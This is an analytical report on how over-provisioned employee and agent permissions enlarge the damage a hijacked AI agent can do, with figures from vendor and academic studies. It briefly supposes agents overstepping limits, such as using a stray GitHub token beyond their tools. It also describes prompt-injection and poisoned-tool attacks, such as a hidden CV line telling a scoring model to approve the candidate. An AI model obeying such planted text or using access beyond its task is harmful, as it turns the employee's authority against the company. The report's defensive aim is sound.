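# How unused employee permissions shape the damage a compromised AI agent can do

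## Permissions, agents and the reach of a compromise

Companies control what people can do in their computer systems by attaching permissions to accounts. Employees usually leave most of their permissions unused, which has long worried security staff because a thief who steals an account's password gets the unused permissions too. AI agents add a new way for unused permissions to cause harm. An AI agent is an AI model that pursues a task by operating other software, for example by searching a mailbox, querying a database, editing files or sending messages. Many agents do this with an employee's own access. If an attacker gains control of such an agent, or the agent makes a mistake, the damage can spread to systems the employee has not opened in years.

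### How a system checks a request

An account is the record by which a system recognises a person or a program. A permission is the right to perform one kind of operation on a resource or class of resources. Reading a customer database and deleting records from it, for example, require separate permissions. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, a 1975 paper by Saltzer and Schroeder, gives the example of an airline. A reservation clerk may make and cancel bookings for passengers whose names the clerk can supply. A boarding clerk may also print the full passenger list for certain flights. The airline might withhold that permission from the reservation clerk so that a police request for a list goes to a sufficiently senior manager.

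Most companies grant permissions through roles, which are named sets of permissions that people or programs receive as a unit. Every new boarding clerk, for example, gets the boarding role. This saves administrators work, but someone who needs only one permission in a role receives all of them.

When a request arrives, the system first has to authenticate the requester, which means establishing who they are, usually with a password or cryptographic key. Authorization then determines whether that account may perform this operation on this resource. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the two because they fail differently. An agent can hold a valid credential and still lack the authority for a particular action. Saltzer and Schroeder wanted systems to check every access to every object and refuse any access that nobody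 had explicitly permitted. But neither authentication nor authorization tests whether the account's owner needs the permission, or who is controlling the program that makes the request.

Programs that act for people usually present a token rather than the person's password. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012), the specification behind much of this traffic, defines an access token as a string that stands for a specific scope, which sets out what the holder may do, and a specific lifetime. In Hardt's example, a printing service needs a customer's photos from a photo-sharing site. The customer logs in to a server that the photo site trusts and approves the printing service's request for access, and the server issues the service a token. The service presents the token to the photo site, which validates it and hands over the photos without the service ever learning the customer's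 password.

Before such tokens existed, the customer would have had to share the password, and anyone who broke into the printing service could have taken everything it protected. A token can grant only some of its owner's rights and can expire within minutes. It can also grant nearly all of those rights if the program asks for them and the owner approves. OAuth is also the main way agents get their access. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a draft from the US standards agency NIST, describes it as the primary authorization method in the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting AI models to tools.

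### Least privilege

Least privilege is one of the eight design principles that Saltzer and Schroeder propose. It says that every program and every user should work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". Its main purpose is to limit the damage from an accident or error. It also means investigators have fewer programs to examine if somebody misuses a privilege.

The principle of least privilege covers programs as well as users, so an agent working for an employee should have only the permissions its own work requires. These should usually be fewer than the employee needs, since the agent usually has one task rather than a whole job. Over-permissioning means holding more permissions than the work requires. Studies tend to estimate it from unused permissions, but some of those may still be needed. An engineer may go a year without restoring a backup and still need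 permission to do so when a server fails.

Saltzer and Schroeder offered their principles as warnings rather than absolute rules, and least privilege comes with no method for finding the smallest set of permissions. For an ordinary application, a developer can work out that set from the application's fixed purpose. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) shows why this fails for agents. Suppose a user tells an agent to post a comment on issue 745 in GitLab, a service where programmers store code and track problems. In GitLab, the agent needs only to open that issue and write in its comment box. If the user then asks for a summary of the same issue, the agent no longer needs to write anything. Nobody could have listed either set of permissions before the user typed the request. Booth and colleagues asked the public how to establish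 least privilege for an agent whose actions nobody can fully predict at deployment.

### From a request to a tool call

Christodorescu and colleagues define agentic computing by a loop in which a model calls tools repeatedly on a user's behalf until the task is done. In their example, a user asks an agent to find mentions of an event in recent emails, summarise what happened and save the summary to a file. The model only produces text. A surrounding program gives it the request and descriptions of the available tools. The model responds with a structured line that names a tool and its inputs, in this case a mailbox search. The program runs the search and adds the results to the model's input. The model then chooses the next call, perhaps to open three messages, and later one to write the file.

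In this arrangement the surrounding program usually holds the tokens. The mail server receives a valid token and a permitted operation, but not the reasoning that led to the request. The model reads whatever the tools return, and this influences its next call. Surapani and colleagues therefore want each action to be authorized at the moment of the tool call. They also point out that the person who made the request, the model that chose the action, the program that holds the credentials and the service that receives the call may be separate parties.

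An agent can use its owner's permissions (delegated access) or have its own account (an agent identity). Microsoft reported in July 2026 guidance that teams often do not decide which of the two applies, or whether the agent combines them. After an incident, they may then know which tool the agent called but not who authorised the action.

The supply of agent tools has grown quickly. Surapani and colleagues cite a count of 177,436 tools that appeared in public Model Context Protocol repositories between November 2024 and February 2026. A rising share of these tools take actions.

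### How an agent comes under someone else's control

An agent is compromised when an attacker directs its actions. Attackers can do this by stealing the agent's credentials, corrupting a tool it uses or planting text that it reads. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and five other cyber security agencies in the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand, covers all three methods. Agents identify themselves to services with secret keys or tokens, which are easier to steal when an organisation shares them among several agents or never changes them. A corrupted tool can send the model instructions instead of genuine results. Some attackers publish malicious tools under names similar to those of legitimate ones so that developers install them by mistake.

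Prompt injection is the route to compromise that is specific to language models. The attacker places text in material that an agent will read, such as an email, a web page or a document, so that the agent treats the text as an instruction. The attacker needs no account on the company's systems. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter who uses a model to score job applications. A candidate hides a sentence in their CV telling the model to approve them, and the model may comply.

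David C's title draws a comparison with an older attack on databases, in which an intruder types commands into a form that expects a name or an address. Programmers learned to prevent it by marking the user's input as data, which the database then never runs as a command. Language models have no equivalent safeguard, because they predict what comes next from a single stream of text, with no enforced line between the user's instructions and the contents of a CV. Developers can label outside text, try to detect attacks, or train models to prioritize the user's instructions. David C expects these measures to make attacks rarer but doubts that any of them will end the problem. Christodorescu and colleagues add that agents often have to follow instructions they find during a task, such as those in a tool's documentation, so developers cannot simply forbid this.

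Constantin's *AI agent security* (2026) reported in July that four research teams had broken AI agents in four different ways within ten days. Their targets included Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser agent, and the memory that an agent keeps between tasks. Companies, as well as criminals, may plant text aimed at agents. According to The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026), Alibaba Cloud had been sending AI agents prompts that sought local data and the agents' operating instructions. The company described this as an anti-abuse measure and said in December that it would stop.

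### The confused deputy

Prompt injection exploits a weakness much older than language models. It turns an agent into a confused deputy, a program with legitimate authority that someone else tricks into using that authority for them. The name comes from Hardy's *The Confused Deputy*, which tells a "nearly true" story about Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers. Tymshare's compiler, a program that translates code into a form the machine can run, had permission to write files in its own directory because it kept usage statistics there. The company's billing file was in the same directory. Users could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output, and one user gave the name of the billing file. The operating system confirmed that the compiler had permission to write there and let it overwrite the billing records.

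Every check in this story worked as designed. The problem, according to Hardy, was that the compiler ran with both the user's authority and its own and had no way to keep them apart. Hardy proposed using capabilities, which are unforgeable tokens that both identify a file and authorise the holder to use it. The user would then have had to give the compiler a token for the billing file, which the user did not have.

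An agent faces a harder version of the compiler's problem. The compiler's designers could at least tell which file name had come from the user. A model blends the user's request with everything else it has read, so David C calls it an "inherently confusable deputy". The practical advice is to assume that an injection will at some point succeed, and to plan for the worst an attacker could do with direct access to the agent's tools. David C also passes on a rule, from an exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, that a model's privileges should drop to those of any party whose text it is processing. An agent would then have no privileged tools while reading email from strangers. The rule is attractive, but it would prevent an email assistant from doing much of what people want it for.

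The Australian Signals Directorate illustrates the danger with a hypothetical procurement agent. To avoid friction, a company gives the agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews those permissions only at launch. An attacker then compromises a minor, low-risk tool in the agent's workflow and can use the agent's permissions to alter contracts and approve payments. The logs look normal because a trusted agent carried out every step.

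### Blast radius

Security engineers use the term blast radius for everything a compromised identity could read, change or destroy, weighted by the harm each action would do. The weighting is essential because the right to delete a company's backups should count for far more than the right to read its holiday calendar.

To estimate a blast radius, one has to separate what an account may do, what its owner does with it, and what an attacker could do with it. The list of permissions shows the first and activity logs show the second, but no single record shows the third. Saltzer and Schroeder explain why with a question: "Is there any way that O'Hara could access file X?" Checking whether O'Hara is on the list of people allowed to open the file is not enough, because someone who is not on the list may still be able to change it, or to change who can change it, and so on up the chain.

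A compromise can reach much further than the permission list suggests. Fadilpašić (2026) reported in *Experts say they were able to create a rogue agent* that security researchers needed only a single edit permission to create a rogue agent on Google's AI platform, and that one compromised agent could take over every other agent in the same project. Microsoft describes an agent with access to email, files, a ticketing system and a code repository. Each connection looks harmless on its own, but together they let the agent correlate data across all four and take actions that nobody authorised as a whole. A compromise can also reach less than the permission list suggests, for instance when the agent's token covers only a fraction of its owner's rights.

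An employee's habits don't limit what an attacker can do. If an employee has permission to export the customer database but has never done so, a hijacked agent with the same access can export it on the first day. However, the number of unused permissions is a poor measure of the danger, because an employee might have hundreds of harmless read permissions they never use and a permission to send money that they use every day.

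The first question is how much of the damage from a compromised agent comes from permissions its user never needed. If most of it does, a company can reduce the damage considerably without taking away any permissions its employees use. If the worst harm comes from everyday permissions, such as sending email, removing unused permissions will achieve little, and the company will have to limit the agent itself. The second question is which remedy reduces exposure the most. A company can redesign its roles, review and revoke old permissions, give the agent fewer permissions than its user, grant access only for short periods, or create a new set of permissions for each task.

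## How unused access builds up and how much there is

Most permissions an employee doesn't need were once useful to someone. A manager approved them for an earlier job, a finished project or a colleague in the same role, and nobody removed them.

### How permissions accumulate

Job changes are the simplest cause. An employee who moves to another department asks for access to its systems immediately because they need it to start work, but nobody has a similar reason to ask for the old access to be removed. *Information Risk in Financial Institutions* (Sinclair, Smith and colleagues, 2007) describes this pattern at large banks, drawing on visits to several of them and three weeks inside the security group of an investment bank. IT staff joked to the researchers that you could trace a person's career through their permissions. Some leftover permissions are harmless until combined with others.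 In one of the paper's examples, an accounts clerk is promoted but keeps the right to write cheques to help at busy times. If the new job also lets the clerk edit and delete the records of those cheques, the clerk can steal money and hide the theft.

New employees can inherit their colleagues' unused permissions. The large investment banks had thousands of systems and millions of different permissions, so it was hard to work out what a newcomer needed. A common shortcut was to copy the permissions of whoever in the department had the most. Someone in their first week could then hold permissions that a colleague had kept through several job changes.

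Temporary access also tends to become permanent. Moolrajani's *Identifying & Reducing Permission Explosion in AWS* describes how this happened at Motive, a vehicle fleet software company where Moolrajani was a security engineering lead. Motive's engineers used Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing platform, through shared roles. When an engineer needed a permission for a one-off task, it was added to the role, and everyone with that role received it and kept it.

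Such a grant reaches everyone who shares the role, and Motive's roles came to cover far more people. The company once had 50 engineers who worked on everything, and roles such as platform-admin, fuel, safety and cards could reach nearly all of its infrastructure. It then grew to 500 engineers who worked on specific areas, and from five teams to 20, but kept the same roles because they still gave people the access they needed. If five roles had divided the engineers evenly, each role would have gone from 10 holders to 100, and a permission added for one engineer would have reached 99 others instead of nine. Each engineer also needed less of the role's access, because their jobs had become narrower.

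Cyera's *96% of Enterprise Permissions Go Unused* (2026) describes something similar in ordinary business software. Companies managed more than 80% of access through fixed profiles, which are bundles of permissions that administrators set up once and then keep adding to. For example, Salesforce, which companies use to keep customer records, recommends giving each user a minimal profile and adding smaller sets of permissions for particular duties, but the companies Cyera examined tended to put most permissions in the profile. Two Salesforce permissions, View All Data and Modify All Data, override the usual rules on who can see or change records. Most of the companies gave administrative access to about 5% of users, though several gave it to nearly 30%.

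Wildcards have the same effect in cloud systems. A wildcard is a symbol, usually an asterisk, that stands for any name. In an AWS policy, "dynamodb:Get*" allows every operation whose name begins with "Get" on Amazon's DynamoDB database, and "dynamodb:*" allows every operation on it. Moolrajani counts about 350 services and 13,750 permissions in AWS, so wildcards save developers a lot of reading. They also cover any matching operations that Amazon adds later, which everyone with the wildcard will be able to perform.

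Companies tolerate unused permissions because missing ones cause more immediate trouble. If an administrator withholds a permission that someone needs, that person's work stops and the administrator hears about it the same day. An unneeded permission causes no visible trouble until somebody misuses it, which may never happen. Sinclair and Smith's *Preventative Directions For Insider Threat Mitigation Via Access Control* describes some extreme cases. Several medical institutions let every clinician open every patient's record, because wrongly withholding one could lead to a death. A power-grid control room let anyone do anything, since an emergency might leave no time to log in. An oil refinery posted the password for its control room on the door.

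Strict rules can also produce excess access. Sinclair and Smith found that people who lacked a permission shared passwords or copied data into spreadsheets, where the company could no longer control or see who had access. In *Minimizing Privilege Assignment Errors in Cloud Services*, Sanders and Yue (2018) regard every access policy as imperfect for this reason. Whoever writes it has to weigh the risk of excess permissions against the effort of correcting missing ones.

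### How the stock grows

A small sum shows how quickly the excess can build up. Suppose an employee needs 100 permissions at any given time and starts with exactly those. Each year the job changes enough that 30 old permissions lose their purpose and 30 new ones become necessary. The company grants all 30 new ones but removes only 10 of the old. After *n* years the employee holds

100 + (30 − 10) × *n*

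permissions. After five years that makes 200, of which the employee needs 100. Nobody has approved anything foolish along the way. Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa (2026), in *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning*, make this point about owners who review requests for more access: individually reasonable additions can still add up to too much. And if a newcomer to the same job copies this account, the newcomer starts with 100 unneeded permissions.

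The total keeps rising for as long as grants outpace removals. It levels off if the company removes a fixed share of the excess each year instead of a fixed number. Suppose an annual clean-up catches a third of the unneeded permissions. If *E* is the excess left after one clean-up, the excess left after the next is

⅔ × (*E* + 30)

which settles at 60. The employee then holds 160 permissions after each clean-up and 190 just before the next. A clean-up that caught half would bring the lasting excess down to 30. So a company that tidies up every year still carries some excess permanently, and the amount depends on how fast jobs change as well as on how thorough the tidying is. Jobs can change very fast. At the investment bank, one business group of 3,000 people went through 1,000 changes to its organisational structure within a few months.

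### Counting what employees use

In March 2026, Cyera and another company, Oso, published joint research on how much of their access employees use. Oso's *Least Privilege Research Report 2026* (2026) covers 2.4 million workers and 3.6 billion permissions, or about 1,500 per worker. It compares what the workers could do with what they did over 90 days. Both companies sell security products, and the report ends with an invitation to book a meeting about them.

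The study uses two measures. "Permission usage" is the share of a worker's permissions that the worker used at least once, where a permission is one kind of operation on one kind of resource. "Resource access" is the share of individual records that workers opened, out of all those they could have opened. An earlier edition of the Oso report illustrates the difference with an invented sales operations manager in a system that holds 500 sales opportunities. The manager has eight permissions, including viewing, editing, deleting, exporting and sharing opportunities. Over 90 days, the manager views 15 opportunities and edits three, which uses two of the eight permissions, or 25%, but only 15 of the 500 records, or 3%.

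When an agent has the same access as its user, permission usage shows how many kinds of action it could take that the user never does, such as deleting or exporting. Resource access shows how many more records it could reach with the actions the user does take. According to Oso, workers opened 9% of the records they could access. Removing every unused permission would still leave many of the other 91% exposed, because reading one record counts as using the permission to read them all.

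Oso's headline is that workers use 4% of their permissions. Cyera attaches the 4% to people instead. Only 4 in 100 workers took any action at all in most applications, and those who did used 17% of the permissions they had there. Oso's report contains these figures too, but they do not combine into its headline. If all workers held equal numbers of permissions, the share in use would be

0.04 × 0.17 = 0.0068

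or about 0.7%. For the overall share to reach 4%, the active workers would have to hold 4/17 of all permissions, which is nearly a quarter, while making up only 4% of the workforce. Each of them would hold about seven times as many as an inactive colleague. That could be true, since heavy users of an application may well have larger roles in it, but neither company reports such a gap. Perhaps the 4% of workers turned into 4% of permissions somewhere in the writing.

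The 4-in-100 figure holds "in most applications", so it describes a typical application rather than the whole workforce. Someone who never opens the purchasing system may spend all day in the customer database.

The 17% figure best suits an agent that works for an active employee. People mostly connect agents to applications they use themselves, so inactive accounts have little bearing on the agent. Those accounts are more of a worry when a thief steals a password. At 17%, an agent that inherits all of its user's permissions in an application can do about six times as many kinds of things there as the user does in 90 days. The share of permissions in use would be lower if the agent could also reach applications the employee never opens.

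Oso also reports that, in the study, 13% of workers had permission to access regulated data, such as health and financial records, and 31% could modify or delete sensitive data. Cyera's version treats the two kinds of data as one, so more workers seem able to alter regulated data than to access it. Oso's wording makes more sense if "sensitive" data is a broader category than "regulated" data.

Oso acknowledges that its data come from companies that already pay for tools to manage access. It assumes these companies are more careful than most, which would mean that other companies have more unused access. But some may have bought the tools because they had a problem. The earlier edition also describes the 2.4 million people as "end users across production applications", so some of them may not have been employees using their own company's systems.

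Counts of permissions from different vendors are hard to compare. Veza, which sells identity-security software, reported in December 2025 that the average identity held 96,000 "entitlements", 64 times Oso's average per worker. Veza's identities include software as well as people, and much of the gap probably comes from what each company counts as one permission. The right to read 500 files is one permission by Oso's definition and could be 500 by another. Veza also found that 38% of accounts were dormant and 8% had no owner in their company's personnel records.

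### Evidence from inside companies

Cyera calls the joint research the first empirical study of how people use permissions in production, but Microsoft had published usage figures for cloud accounts since 2021. Researchers with no commercial interest had studied over-permissioning even earlier, though with fewer figures.

Some of those numbers are second-hand. Sinclair and colleagues heard of cases in which 50–90% of the people with access to a particular data store also had access to information they no longer needed. This is a share of people, so someone with one stale permission counts the same as someone with a hundred.

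The investment bank's own review of permissions is better evidence. It covered the applications that fell under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, the American law on financial reporting. Employees first gave up permissions they thought they could do without, and their managers then reviewed the rest. Most employees lost 30–50% of their permissions in those applications. This figure is closer to a measure of unneeded access than any count from activity logs, because people judged what their own work required. It is far below the 83% that Oso and Cyera found unused even among active workers.

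During the review, some employees gave up permissions that they used, because they did not recognise the description on the form or did not know that one application depended on another. Some business units hardly took part, so they probably kept excess permissions. The result also comes from one bank nearly 20 years ago. Sinclair and Smith concluded from wider research in finance, health care and other industries that over-permissioning was common. They rely on anecdotes, because people are reluctant to go on record about breaking their employer's rules.

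Motive's data come from the inside too, although Moolrajani measured something different again. The utilisation of a permission, in this method, is

(median days on which users used it ÷ days in the period) × (users who used it ÷ users who hold it)

Suppose 20 engineers hold a permission and five of them use it, typically on nine days out of 90. Its utilisation is 0.25 × 0.1, or 0.025. The method averages these values over all permissions in a role and subtracts the result from one to give an "under-utilized" ratio. Motive's overall ratio was 0.93.

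This measure counts a permission as partly unused if people need it only on some days, so Motive could not necessarily have removed 93% of its permissions. If every engineer uses a permission one day a week, for example, its utilisation is one seventh, and it looks 86% under-utilised although the whole team depends on it. The share of permissions that engineers had not used at all is a more useful figure, and in one role it was half. Motive later cut its quality-assurance role from 763 permissions to 286, partly by removing rarely used permissions.

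### Accounts that belong to software

An agent with its own identity has the same kind of account that companies give to other programs. Developers and administrators give programs too many permissions, as they do with people, even though a program's work is more predictable and the right permissions should be easier to choose.

The best-known figure comes from Microsoft's *2023 State of Cloud Permissions Risks Report* (2023), which drew on more than 500 risk assessments and found that identities (the accounts of both people and software) used 1% of the permissions they held. Microsoft's *2021 State of Cloud Permissions Risks Report* (2021) had found that more than 90% of identities used less than 5% of theirs. Microsoft's *2024 State of Multicloud Security Report* (2024) gives the newest figure, 2%, based on 209 million identities in 2023, about 174 million of which belonged to software.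 The 2023 and 2024 reports both promote a Microsoft product for trimming permissions, and the 2024 data come from that product's customers.

These percentages are so small largely because many accounts can do everything. Microsoft found that more than half of identities had access to all permissions and all resources. According to the 2023 report, over 40,000 permissions were available, so an account that held all of them and used 400 would have used about 1%. By the 2024 report the number had grown to 51,000, and the same account doing the same work would have used only 0.8%. The percentage therefore depends partly on how many features the cloud providers have launched. The rise from 1% to 2% may also be partly because the inactive share of software identities fell from 80% to 40% between 2022 and 2023.

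Yeboah-Duako and Datta (2026), in *Permissions on the Loose*, analyzed source code instead of activity logs. Their tool, PrivLess, finds every call to a cloud service in an application's code, looks up the permission each call requires, and compares these permissions with the ones the developer granted. They ran it on 789 serverless applications from public code repositories. These applications are made up of small functions that a cloud provider, in this case AWS, runs on demand.

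One of the applications manages a list of tasks. It has five functions, which create, list, fetch, update and delete tasks in a single database table. Each function needs one permission, but the developer gave all five the same six, making 30 grants where five would do. An attacker who took over the function that lists tasks could use it to delete them. Of the 789 applications, 699 used a single policy for all their functions.

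The paper's introduction reports that applications had 418.75 permissions on average and needed 1.55. The detailed results give averages of about 680 and 2.4, and the paper does not explain the difference. Both sets of averages are misleading about the typical application. The median number of permissions was nine, the median number needed was one, and 47.7% of applications had more permissions than they needed.

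Wildcards account for nearly all of the gap between the average and the median. The 184 applications that used wildcards to grant operations averaged 2,878 permissions each, while the other 605 averaged about 15. Fewer than a quarter of the applications held about 98% of all the permissions in the study. In a restaurant-ordering application, one wildcard gave each of 11 functions 47 permissions for a service that installs new versions of software. These made up 517 of the application's 570 permissions, although none of the functions ever called that service.

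About one application in ten appears to have had unneeded permissions for privilege escalation, which would let an attacker acquire further permissions. Yeboah-Duako and Datta report 18.8%, but they found escalation permissions in only 93 of 789 applications (11.8%), and 19 applications needed them. Another 12 applications had permissions that could help an attacker avoid detection, for example by deleting logs, and none needed them.

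The sample consists of open-source projects, including at least one starter template, so it may not represent the software that companies run internally. PrivLess can also miss calls that an application makes through third-party code. When Yeboah-Duako and Datta tested the reduced permissions on a few applications, one function stopped working for this reason. Deployment problems prevented them from testing some of the other applications.

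A still higher figure comes from GitHub, where programmers store code and set up workflows, which are scripts that run automatically, for instance to test each change. *Characterizing the Security of GitHub CI Workflows*, a 2022 study by Koishybayev and colleagues cited by Parkinson and colleagues, found that 99.8% of about 447,000 workflows were over-privileged, with permission to write to the repository as well as read it. A share so close to 100% suggests that hardly anyone changed the default setting. Legit Security's later *Announcing The State of GitHub Actions Security Report* reports that 86% of workflows do not limit the permissions of their tokens. This measure is slightly different, because a workflow with no stated limit may need all the access it gets, so the two figures do not show whether practice has improved.

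### Unused and unneeded

People may need permissions that activity logs show they haven't used. Oso treats unused access as unneeded when it finds that workers opened 9% of the data and concludes that they have ten times the access they need. In an example from Oso's earlier edition, a customer support team of 200 people can open 50,000 customer records and opens 4,000 of them over 90 days. The other 46,000 would be unneeded only if the team could have known in advance which customers would get in touch.

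The opposite mistake is to assume that people needed all the access they used. Sinclair and Smith mention hospital employees who read the records of celebrity patients, and a bank employee who monitored an ex-girlfriend's balance. An activity log would count both as use, and a company that relied on the log would leave that access in place.

Engineers who trim permissions automatically need a rule for deciding which ones to keep. D'Antoni, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Reducing Privilege for Access Control Policies*, assume that a policy should allow no more than an application has been seen to do, for example in 90 days of AWS logs. Yeboah-Duako and Datta object that logs miss any part of a program that did not run during that period. Reading the source code avoids this problem for software. There is no equivalent for employees, so a company has to rely on logs, job descriptions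 or asking people.

How much access looks unused depends heavily on how long the company observes it. If an employee needs a permission at regular intervals and the company starts watching on a random day, the chance that the permission looks unused is the fraction of the interval that the observation period doesn't cover, or zero if the period is longer than the interval.

| How often the employee needs it | 30 days of logs | 90 days of logs | 365 days of logs |
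|---|---|---|---|
| Every month | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Every quarter | 67% | 1% | 0% |
| Every year | 92% | 75% | 0% |
| Every three years | 97% | 92% | 67% |

Oso and Cyera used a 90-day period, which is long enough to catch nearly all monthly and quarterly work. It misses three quarters of the permissions that people need once a year, such as those for closing the annual accounts. Cyera says that companies can revoke access no one exercises "without anyone noticing". That is probably right for much of this access, but accountants would notice if they could not close the annual accounts in January.

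A longer period, though, includes work that people no longer do. If an employee changed jobs eight months ago, the permissions for the old job will still appear as used in a year of logs. In a company that reorganises as often as the investment bank did, 12 months of activity may cover two or three different jobs. A company could restart the count whenever someone changes jobs, but it would then have to wait a year for the logs to cover that person's annual tasks.

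A rarely used permission can still be important. A refinery may need an emergency shutdown only once in several years, but someone must be able to do it immediately. Such permissions are also among the most damaging for an attacker to obtain. A company that ranks its unused permissions by potential harm will find some at the top that its staff cannot give up.

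## How an employee's access reaches an agent

An employee's unused permissions make an agent more dangerous only if the agent can use them. Some agents work with the access of whoever makes the request, some with the access of whoever built them, and others have their own accounts.

### Delegated access

Under delegated access, the agent's token can't give it more access than the employee has. In Microsoft's example, a user called Tom grants an application the Files.Read.All permission. The application can read only the files Tom can already open, including those he created, those colleagues shared with him, and those that belong to his teams and groups. GitHub's *Managing your personal access tokens* describes the same limit. An employee can create a token with a scope for administering an organisation, but the token gives no administrative access unless the employee is an owner of that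 organisation.

What the agent can do is therefore the overlap of three sets. Parkinson and colleagues define an agent's effective authority as all the pairs of an operation and a resource that it can bring about at a given moment, directly or through any credential or tool server within its reach. A tool server is a program that carries out an agent's tool calls. Under delegated access,

effective authority = *U* ∩ *S* ∩ *T*

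where *U* is what the user may do, *S* is what the token's scopes allow and *T* is what the connected tools can do. The symbol ∩ means that a pair has to be in all three sets.

When a company takes a permission away from an employee, the agent loses it only if the agent's token and tools both allowed it. Suppose an employee can read, edit and delete files in 100 folders. The agent's token covers reading and editing in all of them, but its only tool reads files. Removing the employee's right to edit or delete changes nothing for the agent, because its tool could only read files anyway. Removing the employee's access to 60 old folders leaves the agent with 40, because the token and the tool had let it read files in all 100.

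The rule seems to hold in simple cases. In May 2026 Microsoft asked its own assistant, Copilot, and the business versions of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude to summarise files in SharePoint, Microsoft's system for sharing documents. All four could open an ordinary file that the user had access to, and none could open a file that the user had no access to. In a harder test, an administrator had restricted a site to certain groups. Claude's answer to a user outside those groups revealed that a file there existed and included a rough summary based on search data. Microsoft published the tests to argue for Copilot over its rivals.

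### A GitHub token

Parkinson and colleagues show how far an agent's access can exceed its task. A user connects a coding assistant to GitHub and asks it to summarise the open issues in one repository, the store for a single project. The task requires two read-only tools on that repository. But the user has given the assistant one of GitHub's older "classic" tokens with the "repo" scope, which lets the assistant use about 40 tools, 16 of which can write, in every repository the user can reach.

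According to GitHub's *Scopes for OAuth apps*, the repo scope also lets its holder manage an organisation's projects, invitations, team memberships and webhooks, which send automatic messages to other systems. It does not cover deleting a repository, which needs a separate scope, so a company would not limit this agent by taking away the employee's right to delete repositories.

Suppose the user can reach 50 repositories, and assume for simplicity that the user can write to all of them and that every tool works in each. The agent then has 2,000 combinations of a tool and a repository, and the task needs two. Different limits would leave it with the following:

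| Limit | Combinations left | Of which can write |
|---|---|---|
| Classic token, all 40 tools | 2,000 | 800 |
| Same, but the user loses access to 25 repositories | 1,000 | 400 |
| Classic token, only the two needed tools | 100 | 0 |
| Token that can only read the one repository, all tools | 24 | 0 |
| Token that can only read the one repository, two tools | 2 | 0 |

Halving the number of repositories the user can access would be a drastic clean-up, but the agent could still write to 400 of them. If the agent's token covers only one repository, the clean-up makes no difference to the agent, as long as the user keeps access to that repository.

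GitHub offers both of the narrower settings. Users can connect individual tools, and the newer "fine-grained" tokens can restrict an agent to reading chosen repositories and public ones (GitHub, 2025). But GitHub lists several things that users can't yet do with these tokens, such as access more than one organisation at once or contribute to a public project they don't belong to. An employee who needs to do either has a good reason to use a classic token. Parkinson and colleagues note that a read-only token would also be too narrow if the user next asked the assistant to fix a failing build.

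GitHub (2026) announced that its tool server would automatically hide any tools that a classic token's scopes don't cover. This stops the model from attempting calls that would fail, but it doesn't reduce the access a broad token grants.

### Agents on the employee's own machine

A programmer who runs an agent on their own computer may give it credentials saved there. GitHub's instructions for its tool server show users how to keep a token in a local file and pass it to the server a coding agent will use. GitHub recommends minimal scopes and a different token for each project. With the token, the agent can do only what both the programmer's permissions and the token's scopes allow.

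The tool list may not limit an agent that can open files and run commands, though. GitHub accepts these tokens in place of a password on the command line, so if the agent found a classic token on the machine, it could use it to send GitHub requests that none of its connected tools would make.

The same is true of any other usable credential the agent can reach, such as a key to a cloud account. The agent can then act as the employee in every system those credentials open, even if nobody meant to connect the agent to that system.

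### The builder's credentials

Some agents use their builder's permissions instead of the user's. In Copilot Studio, Microsoft's product for building agents with little programming, an agent's builder can use their own credentials to connect its tools to other services. Microsoft warns that users may then retrieve information or take actions that only the builder's account allows. According to Pentyala (2025), Copilot Studio displays a similar warning when the builder publishes the agent.

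Suppose a finance manager builds an agent to answer questions about expenses and connects it to a database that also holds the payroll. If the agent's tool can query the whole database, a trainee who uses the agent can get at the payroll, and so can an outsider who plants an instruction in a document the agent reads. Removing permissions from the trainee's account won't prevent this, but removing the manager's access to the payroll would protect it from everyone who uses the agent. A company that wants to trim permissions might therefore start with the people who build agents for others.

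An agent's settings may not show everything it can read. *Overpermissioned AI Agents* (Aman A., 2026) describes an agent whose settings show access to one SharePoint library. Its maker belongs to a group that can read every SharePoint site in the company, including personnel records and documents about mergers. Aman A., who works for the security company Obsidian, concludes that the agent can read all of those sites too. That follows only if nothing in the tool itself restricts the agent to the one library.

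In TechNadu's *How Microsoft Copilot Studio Creator Permissions Expand the Blast Radius*, Simon Maxwell-Stewart of the security company BeyondTrust says that Copilot Studio uses the creator's credentials by default. Microsoft's documentation says that Copilot Studio enables both kinds of credentials by default. Both statements can be true if Microsoft lets creators choose but selects their own credentials unless they change the setting.

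Administrators can forbid makers to use their own credentials. A Microsoft notice that Itelio republished gave 25 August 2026 as the general release date for this control. It is off by default. When it is on, every tool call needs a signed-in user, so agents that run on a schedule or in the background stop working.

Aman A. also warns that an agent can keep using its maker's credentials after the maker leaves the company. Whether this works depends on the service. For example, GitHub's personal tokens stop working on a resource when their owner loses access to it.

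### Agents with their own accounts

An agent identity does not depend on anyone else's credentials, but the agent may still receive an employee's permissions. A company that wants an agent to do some of an analyst's work can assign it the analyst role, including the permissions analysts never use, or copy one analyst's permissions, as banks did for new employees. If the company later removes permissions from the role, an agent assigned that role loses them too. Removing them only from the analyst's account does not change the agent's copy.

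The permissions of the person asking no longer restrict the agent automatically. An application that holds Microsoft's Files.Read.All permission on Tom's behalf can read only the files Tom can, but one that holds the permission of the same name in its own right can read any file in the organisation. An administrator has to approve the second kind, and Microsoft blocks some high-risk permissions for agent identities altogether.

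An agent's role can grow just as an employee's can. In an example from Microsoft's July guidance, a team gives an agent a broad "Reader" role to find problems, then grants the agent more access than it needs when the job expands to fixing them. Some teams also leave an agent with the owner or administrator role they gave it to get a trial working.

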